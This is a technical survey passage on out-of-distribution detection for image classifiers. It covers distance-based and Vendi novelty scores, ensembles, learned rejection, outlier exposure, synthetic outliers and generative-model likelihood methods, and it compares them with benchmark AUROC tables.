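*fDBD*, which Liu and Qin proposed in 2024, measures the distance from an image's features to the boundaries where the predicted label would change. The boundary between the predicted class $p$ and another class $c$ consists of the points where their logits are equal. With logits $z$ and final-layer weight vectors $w$, the distance to it is

$$\frac{z_p - z_c}{\|w_p - w_c\|}$$

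fDBD averages this distance over all the other classes and divides the average by the distance from the image's features to the mean of all training features. A known image usually lies deep inside the region of its class, so a small result is a reason to reject. The division is needed because features far from the centre tend to be far from all boundaries, whether or not they are familiar.

fDBD is fast because the network has already calculated the logits and the score uses only a single mean from the training data. It is less accurate than the best distance scores. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, its FPR@95 averaged 47.8%, better than MSP's 52.7% but much worse than Mahalanobis++'s 34.9%. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.886, lower than MSP's 0.899.

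### Novelty as added diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training images. The *Vendi score* of a collection is roughly the number of distinct items in it. The version they use for each class is

$$\text{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between items, scaled to add up to one. Three identical feature vectors have a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1, so their score is 1. A fourth identical vector changes nothing. A fourth vector at right angles to the others produces eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4 and raises the score to 1.6.

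Recalculating all the eigenvalues for every image would be slow, so Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest one for each class, $\lambda_c$, and its direction $u_c$. For a class with many images, the increase in the logarithm of the Vendi score, multiplied by the class size, is then approximately

$$2\left(1 - \frac{(u_c^\top\hat\phi)^2}{\lambda_c}\right)$$

The squared term measures how closely the new image's features align with the main direction of the class, and $\lambda_c$ is the average of the same quantity over the training images. The approximation is therefore zero for an image that is as well aligned as the average class member and rises to 2 for one at right angles. The final score sums these values over the most probable classes, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Developers can also subtract a version computed without class labels, as in the relative Mahalanobis score.

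For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the monitor stores about 2 million numbers, compared with 6 million for Mahalanobis and 2.6 billion for KNN. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the score kept its accuracy when they calculated it from 1% of the training data.

### Why the ranking depends on the network

All these scores depend on how a network arranges its features. Training doesn't control this directly, because it optimizes for separating the known classes, and many arrangements do that equally well. Yang, Kim and Bahk tested three distance scores on the networks they used for ASH and the other logit methods in the previous section, and on two smaller networks. The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD datasets.

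| Network and known data | MSP | KNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.811 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.744 | 0.808 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.825 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.799 | 0.448 | 0.772 | 0.841 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.879 | 0.893 |

KNN is the best of the four on the ResNet-18 and worse than chance on the ViT. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this to *hubness*, a problem in spaces with many dimensions where a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of a large share of all other points. OOD images can then seem close to the training data. The original Mahalanobis score, by contrast, does much better on the two transformers than on the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50. Its weak point is the estimated covariance matrix, which can be misleading when there are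 many features and their lengths vary.

KNN does not fail on every ViT, however. Kim and Yoon report an average AUROC of 0.834 for KNN on a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. If one of the three had scored 0.448, the average could not have exceeded 0.816, even with perfect results on the other two. The two groups may have used different trained weights, values of $k$ or numbers of stored images.

The ranking of distance and logit methods reverses between network types. In Kim and Yoon's tests, ASH and SCALE performed best on the ResNet-50, slightly ahead of MahaVar. MahaVar came first on the Swin-B and the ViT-B. On the Swin-B, SCALE's AUROC dropped to 0.636 and ASH's to 0.232. Mahalanobis distances only measure deviations from a mean, so they do not need the sparse, non-negative features that a ReLU produces.

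The training recipe can matter as much as the type of network. Müller and Hein tested two ViT-B/16 networks with the same design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 84.5% and 85.1%, but different training. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other. Mahalanobis++ narrowed the gap, with rates of 28.3% and 38.2%. Rescaling can't help where the features contain no usable signal about an unfamiliar image, a limit that a later section examines. But developers don't need any OOD images to check for the problem that Mahalanobis++ corrects. They can compare the lengths of their network's training features with those that a Gaussian would produce.

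## Scores that change training or average several predictions

The logit and distance scores use one trained classifier and usually need only one run per image. With more computation, developers can compare the predictions of several networks, train a network to predict its own mistakes, or show it unfamiliar images during training. Most of these methods can also change the predicted labels, so classification accuracy matters as well as the quality of the rejection score.

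### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks with the same design and the same training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed measuring uncertainty this way in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different order, which is enough to make the networks' predictions differ. By default there are five. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the $M$ networks' probabilities:

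$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets varied predictions from a single network. Developers normally switch off random units only during training, but this method also switches them off when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights. Each run switches off different units and so acts as one such setting. Training needs no extra computation, but each new image needs dozens of runs. In the tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, ensembles matched or beat dropout.

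### Doubt and disagreement

The average prediction hides whether the networks agreed. Suppose two networks classify two images as cat or dog.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% cat | 50% cat | 50% cat | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 99% cat | 1% cat | 50% cat | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Both networks are unsure about image A. For image B, each is nearly certain and they contradict each other. MSP and entropy, computed from the average, are the same for both images. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) gives this as the reason to measure disagreement directly. Writing $H$ for entropy, the total splits into two parts:

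$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The last term, called *mutual information*, is the average KL divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. The same formula works for dropout, with runs in place of networks.

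The average entropy is meant to capture *data uncertainty* (aleatoric), as when a blurred photograph could show either animal. Disagreement is meant to capture *knowledge uncertainty* (epistemic), which arises when the training data did not determine the answer. According to *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022), networks should agree on familiar images and disagree on OOD images. Disagreement would then be the natural score for new classes.

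Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this idea in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and tried to detect images from nine OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Entropy (total, for the ensemble) | 0.860 | 0.882 |
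| Average entropy | – | 0.881 |
| Disagreement | – | 0.835 |
| Energy (averaged, for the ensemble) | 0.886 | 0.902 |

Disagreement did worse than the entropy of a single network. The gap was especially wide on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, at 0.820 against 0.896. The formula helps explain this. Total entropy cannot exceed $\log K$, so when each network spreads its probability over many classes, disagreement cannot be large. OOD images often produce such predictions, and they then get low disagreement scores because every network is unsure. The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its images were selected because a trained network makes confident predictions on them.

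Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler reason why ensembles help. Each network mistakes different OOD images for familiar ones, so averaging the scores reduces the effect of any one network's mistakes. This works for any score, and averaged energy was the best in their tests. But energy on one network beat total entropy on five, so a better score is worth trying before training four more networks. Averaging also cannot help when all the networks make the same mistake, as a later section discusses.

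Disagreement is a poor choice for catching ordinary errors too. On CIFAR-100 test images, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that MSP was better than disagreement for deciding which predictions to reject. Errors come from both ambiguous images and gaps in the model's knowledge, and disagreement measures only the gaps. Disagreement may be more useful when many familiar images are ambiguous, since total entropy would flag those as well. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that curated datasets contain few such images, which favours total entropy in benchmarks.

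### Learning when to reject

Developers can also train a network to produce the rejection score. *ConfidNet*, which Corbière and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the probability of the *true* class from a trained classifier's features. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 70% for cat and 25% for dog. The maximum softmax probability is 70%, which looks fairly safe, but ConfidNet's target for this image is 25%. With $K$ classes, the predicted label must be right if the true-class probability is above one half and wrong if it is below $1/K$.

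The true class is unknown in use, so ConfidNet has to learn the target from labelled images, normally the classifier's own training set. It minimizes the squared difference

$$\big(\hat c(x) - p_y(x)\big)^2$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is its estimate and $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class $y$. For every correctly labelled image, the true class is also the top class, so the target equals the maximum softmax probability. Only errors teach ConfidNet something that MSP does not already contain. If a classifier gets 99.5% of 50,000 training images right, that leaves 250 useful examples. Labelled images kept out of the classifier's training would contain more errors, but then the classifier has less data to learn from.

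*Deep Gamblers*, which Ziyin Liu and colleagues also proposed in 2019, is the method behind DG-Res, the earlier system with an extra output for "no answer". The idea comes from betting on horses. The network divides its money among $K$ classes and a reserve. A bet on the true class pays $o$ times the stake, other bets are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. If $p_y$ is the share bet on the true class and $p_0$ is the reserve, the training loss is

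$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_0}{o}\right)$$

The reserve $p_0$ then serves as the rejection score. Suppose there are ten classes and the payout is 2. If one class has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the remainder equally, the best strategy is to bet 80% on that class and keep 20%. At a 60% chance, the best bet falls to 20% and the reserve rises to 80%. Below 50%, betting loses money on average, so the network should keep everything. In general, betting is worthwhile only if some class has a probability above $1/o$, so the payout sets the threshold for rejection, as the rejection cost does in Chow's rule.

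Having few training errors is a problem for this method too. Once the network assigns nearly all its probability to the right class for every training image, moving any of it to the reserve increases the loss. Training then pushes the reserve towards zero, and the network learns little about when to abstain.

The comparisons described earlier gave mixed results for these two methods, and a later section ranks them on a wider range of failures.

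### Changing the training loss

Standard training minimizes *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Other losses arrange the features differently, which could make OOD images easier to detect. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three alternatives in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*:

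- *Prototype loss* learns a central point for each class and pulls the class's images towards it.
- *Triplet loss* takes three images at a time and makes two of the same class lie closer together than two of different classes, by a set margin.
- *Average precision loss* ranks the images of each class above all other images on that class's output.

They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on each of three datasets and chose the training settings by validation accuracy. The table shows average accuracy and AUROC.

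| Known data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| | Prototype | 95.1% | 0.879 | 0.913 |
| | Triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| | Average precision | 94.9% | 0.888 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| | Prototype | 78.2% | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| | Triplet | 69.0% | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| | Average precision | 77.2% | 0.793 | 0.777 |
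| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| | Prototype | 86.1% | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| | Triplet | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| | Average precision | 86.7% | 0.825 | 0.905 |

The alternatives to cross-entropy have a small advantage on CIFAR-10 that disappears on datasets with more classes. Triplet loss lowers accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and by more than 18 on ImageNet-200, probably because informative sets of three images become harder to find. Cross-entropy is the safest default of the four losses.

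The rejection score varied along with the loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, average precision networks used entropy, and the other two used MSP or entropy, whichever did better on validation data. Genç and colleagues therefore describe their results as a comparison of pairs of loss and score. They also tested only one network design.

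### Outlier exposure

None of those losses shows the network an unfamiliar image. *Outlier exposure* does. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The developer collects a set of auxiliary images outside the known classes and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{known image}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right)}_{\text{outlier}}$$

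The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a known image $x$. The second is lowest when the network assigns equal probability to every class for an outlier $x'$. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for uniform probabilities and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. $\lambda$ weights the second term, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. After training, the monitor can use MSP as before, running the network once per image.

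The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, after images that also appear in CIFAR were removed. Ten further rounds of training raised average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100. The outliers used for testing came from other datasets. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers also became better at rejecting emojis and letters, so the training outliers need not resemble the images the monitor must reject.

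Other choices of outliers helped little or not at all. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to known images, the network memorized the noise pattern and did no better on new kinds of OOD image. Pictures from an image generator raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real, varied photographs raised it to 0.972. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped, but 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as the whole collection.

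### When the outliers come from the test's source

The benefit is less even in more recent tests. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with outlier exposure on a ResNet-18. The table shows MSP's AUROC and the classifier's accuracy before and after exposure.

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 → 0.948 | 0.907 → 0.960 | 95.1% → 94.6% |
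| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 → 0.883 | 0.778 → 0.814 | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 → 0.845 | 0.901 → 0.882 | 86.4% → 85.8% |

On CIFAR-100, detection improved more for near-OOD images than for far-OOD images, even though near-OOD images are normally harder to detect. One likely reason is that the training outliers and part of the near-OOD test set both came from Tiny ImageNet, though from different classes. The network may have partly learned to recognize the dataset. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a network can separate two datasets by how the pictures look instead of what they show. On ImageNet-200, the outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, and detection of far-OOD images got worse.

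Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the uniform target. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, but the uniform target gives all three classes equal probability. Their method, AOE, flattens the network's prediction for each outlier with a learned temperature and uses the result as the target. This raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.814 to 0.860. On ImageNet-200 it reached 0.892, still below the 0.901 of a network trained without outliers.

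The benefit can be very large when a classifier has a narrow task. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and used 1,600 ImageNet-O photographs as outliers. Besides outlier exposure, Shah tried adding an "unknown" class and energy fine-tuning, which pushes the energy scores of known images below one limit and those of outliers above another. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on the five classes, and the other columns give AUROC.

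| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| "Unknown" class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without outliers, the classifier was usually more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Shah leaves the "unknown" class out of the ranking because it was trained on labelled OOD images, but the other two methods used the same 1,600 photographs. The "unknown" class's result also contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that a reject class did less well than outlier exposure. Shah trained the "unknown" class from general pretrained weights, but only fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier for the other two methods. The test was also fairly easy for a network that had learned what an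 orchard photograph looks like, and diseased leaves from another crop would be harder.

### Synthetic outliers

A suitable collection of outliers may not exist, especially for near-OOD images. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even a carefully chosen one may miss the fine distinctions a task depends on. Some methods therefore create outliers from the known data. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du et al., 2022) creates feature vectors instead of pictures. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples points from the low-probability outer region and trains the network to give them higher energy scores than known images.

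Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that real features are often not Gaussian, so these points may land in unhelpful places. Their method, GCOS, works as follows:

1. For each class, find the directions in which the features vary least.
2. Start at the class mean and move along one of these directions.
3. Stop where the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles for a set of known images. The point is then unusual but not absurdly easy to reject.
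4. Train the network to separate the energy scores of these points from those of known images by a margin.

The method was tested on four datasets, where the out-of-distribution (OOD) images were digits in swapped colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial objects and retinas with other diseases. NCIS, another recent method, uses an image generator to create outlier images. The table gives AUROC.

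| Method | Digits | Dogs | Objects | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.697 |
| VOS | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.705 |
| NCIS | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.753 |
| GCOS | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.792 |

VOS made detection much worse on the industrial objects, so synthetic outliers can also do harm. The digits and the objects keep their true class, so they are examples of covariate shift. A monitor that rejects all of them may reject many correct predictions.

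### Cost and accuracy

An ensemble of five takes five times the training, storage and computation per image, but it also makes better predictions. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, the error rate fell from 19.0% for an average single network to 16.3% for the ensemble. Outlier exposure requires finding outliers and training for an additional period, but it usually adds no computation when the classifier is in use. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point in Wan and colleagues' tests. Some variants lower accuracy more. DOE, which transforms outliers to make them harder, reduced it from 86.4% to 79.9% on ImageNet-200.

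A good post-hoc score sometimes beats retraining. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), retraining with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.975 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.959 for the post-hoc score Mahalanobis++. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ did better, scoring 0.881 to outlier exposure's 0.816.

Their own method, RecOE, did better than both, with 0.987 and 0.911. It learns one set of feature directions that describes known images and another that describes outliers, then compares how well each set reconstructs a new image's features. The advantage depends on the outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a lower AUROC than plain outlier exposure (0.808 compared with 0.858) but a better (lower) FPR@95.

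RecOE also raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%, but probably only because of the extra training on known images. The starting network was unusually weak for a ResNet-50, and plain outlier exposure raised its accuracy just as much. Another version of RecOE leaves the network unchanged and learns only the two sets of directions, which cut training time on ImageNet from 73 to 7 minutes per pass through the data. It reached an AUROC of 0.882, practically the same as Mahalanobis++.

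## Scores from a second model

A second model that runs beside the classifier can also provide the rejection score. Like other separated rejectors, it can detect only unfamiliar inputs, so "unsafe" means OOD in this section. The second model is usually a generative model trained on the known images or a vision-language model pretrained on images and captions from the web.

### Likelihood

A generative model learns what its training images look like, without using their labels. Many such models can also calculate a probability density $p(x)$, called the *likelihood*, for any picture $x$. In 1994, Bishop proposed refusing inputs with a low density, because a classifier has probably seen few examples like them. The rejection score is

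$$s_{\text{lik}} = -\log p(x)$$

An *autoregressive model*, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities of the actual values. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, which gives an estimate of the likelihood. A *normalizing flow*, such as Glow, turns the picture into a vector of noise $z = f(x)$ through reversible steps. Its likelihood has two terms:

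$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the noise, usually under a standard Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around the picture.

Researchers often report *bits per dimension*, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

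Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and gave it house numbers from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A monitor that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

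PixelCNN and a VAE also gave higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. The same happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with models trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. However, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. Averaging five flows did not help, and stopping the training early would not help either. Pictures of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

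### Why simple pictures get high likelihoods

One cause is that some datasets vary less than others. Suppose a model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 in each of 3,072 dimensions, which matches the known images exactly. Images from a new source have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1. Apart from a constant, the log-density in each dimension is $-d^2/8$, where $d$ is the deviation from the mean. This term averages −0.5 for the known images and −0.125 for the new ones. Summed over all dimensions, even this exact model gives the new images a log-density that is 1,152 higher on average.

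Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less. For flows whose volume term is constant, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which this smaller spread gives house numbers a higher likelihood, whatever weights the flow has learned. The approximation also predicts that moving pixel values toward middle gray should raise the likelihood of any picture, and this happened in their tests.

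Another cause is the way flows process images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examined the layers of a common type of flow. Each layer predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow trained on images of clothing can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit just as well. The flows had the capacity to tell datasets apart, since they did so when explicitly trained to, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

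### The typicality test

In the Gaussian example, nearly all the known images lie about $2\sqrt{3072} \approx 111$ units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little space near it that almost no images fall there. The images from the new source lie only about 55 units out, which is too close to the centre for ordinary samples, so they can be detected by their unusually high density.

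In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed rejecting likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a single image, the score is

$$s_{\text{typ}} = \left|-\log p(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(x_i)\right|$$

where the $x_i$ are the training images. They noted that flows trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything like a house number, which fits the idea that house numbers have high density but lie where the model almost never draws samples.

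They mostly applied the test to batches of images, replacing $-\log p(x)$ with its average over the batch. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. A monitor usually has to check one image at a time, which is harder. The test also fails when unfamiliar images get almost the same likelihoods as familiar ones. This happened when a PixelCNN trained on clothing was given pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

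Not everyone accepts typicality as the explanation. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that the models assign wrong likelihoods in regions with no training data, and that good likelihoods on familiar test images cannot rule this out. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that some energy-based models, another type of generative model, give these outliers lower likelihoods, though the densities they assign to outliers can also be inaccurate. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), simple pictures can occupy a region so thin that even a high density adds up to little probability. It recommends adding a second threshold, on the estimated number of directions in which images can vary around the input.

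### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that background pixels can dominate the likelihood. For a model trained on clothing, a picture's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so they can get a high likelihood.

Their remedy is to train a second generative model on the same images after replacing a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the shapes of objects but keeps general properties such as large dark areas. If $p_0$ is the density from this background model, the score is

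$$s_{\text{ratio}} = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x)$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing as the known data and digits as OOD, and from 0.095 to 0.930 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as OOD. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using other OOD images, such as gray versions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

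*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background likelihood widens the average gap between the groups only if the background model gives OOD images a higher likelihood than known ones. If it gives them a lower likelihood, the subtraction narrows the gap.

A general-purpose file compressor can replace the background model. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found that likelihood closely follows how simple a picture is. When they made random noise progressively coarser, until only one flat colour remained, its likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9. They subtracted the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

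$$s_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. A flat picture takes few bits under the generative model but even fewer after compression, so it no longer looks familiar. The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Likelihood | With complexity subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
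| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The AUROC in the last row should be close to 0.5, because those photographs are not OOD. Serrà and colleagues compared every test set with the *training* images, so part of each result may come from the model having already seen the training images. This matters most for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the AUROC is only about 0.1 higher than for the CIFAR-10 test set. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was just 0.535.

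*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several of these repairs as comparing the known images with a stand-in for the OOD images. On that interpretation, the damaged pictures and the compressor are two guesses about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and how well each repair works depends on how accurate its guess is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection, discussed in a later section.

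### Reconstruction error

Some scores avoid likelihood altogether. An *autoencoder* compresses a picture $x$ and rebuilds it as $R(x)$. If it has learned to do this only for familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as a score:

$$s_{\text{rec}} = \|x - R(x)\|^2$$

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty with autoencoders, which is choosing the size of the compressed code. The autoencoder blurs familiar images as well if the code is too small, and can copy any input, including OOD images, if it is too large. The right size depends on the dataset, and a developer without OOD images has no direct way to find it.

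Diffusion models avoid the need to choose a single code size. The monitor adds noise to the picture, uses the model to remove it and compares the result with the original. More noise hides more of the picture, so the amount of noise has the same role as the code size. The monitor can try a range of noise levels without retraining, but it has to run the model many times.

DisCoPatch trains a discriminator to tell real image patches from ones that a VAE reconstructed or generated. Only the discriminator runs after training. The VAE's reconstructions lack fine detail, as blurred photographs do, which makes them useful examples of covariate shift. DisCoPatch had an AUROC of 0.955 for telling corrupted ImageNet images from clean ones and 0.950 for detecting near-OOD images. Like any monitor for covariate shift, it refuses some predictions that would be correct.

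### Signal in the Noise

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) returned to flows in *The Signal in the Noise*. Their method, SITN, uses the noise vector that the flow produces instead of the likelihood. If the flow is accurate, it turns a familiar picture into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The numbers for an OOD picture should deviate from that pattern in some way.

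1. Train a flow on the known images. Bomatter and colleagues used a *continuous* flow, which moves gradually between noise and picture.
2. Run it backwards on a new picture to get the noise vector $z$, with $D$ values.
3. Check whether the values follow the bell curve. Sort them from $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(D)}$ and calculate the Anderson-Darling statistic, where $\Phi(v)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $v$:
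$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$
4. Check whether the values are independent. Split the noise into frequencies and divide the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean. The result, $S_{\text{CV}}$, is about 1 for pure noise and higher if a repeated pattern makes some frequencies stand out.
5. For each statistic, find the share of held-out familiar images with a value no higher than the new picture's. The larger of the two shares is the rejection score.

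A picture's score is the higher of its two test results, so one suspicious result is enough to make the score high. If its values fit the bell curve worse than those of 70% of familiar images, and its frequencies are more uneven than those of 99%, its score is 0.99.

The Gaussian density of $z$ depends only on the sum of its squared values, so rearranging the values does not change the density, even if they form an obvious checkerboard. The frequency check can detect such a pattern, and many images of house numbers produced one.

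The table gives AUROC for single images. All the scores use the same kind of flow.

| Known images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
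| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

SITN is the only score here that never falls below 0.6. Subtracting complexity fixes the original CIFAR-10 failure but worsens results for a flow trained on faces, a case Serrà and colleagues had not reported. Bomatter and colleagues also tried WAIC, an earlier method that penalizes disagreement among several generative models. It reached only 0.332 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, because the flows disagreed about equally on both datasets.

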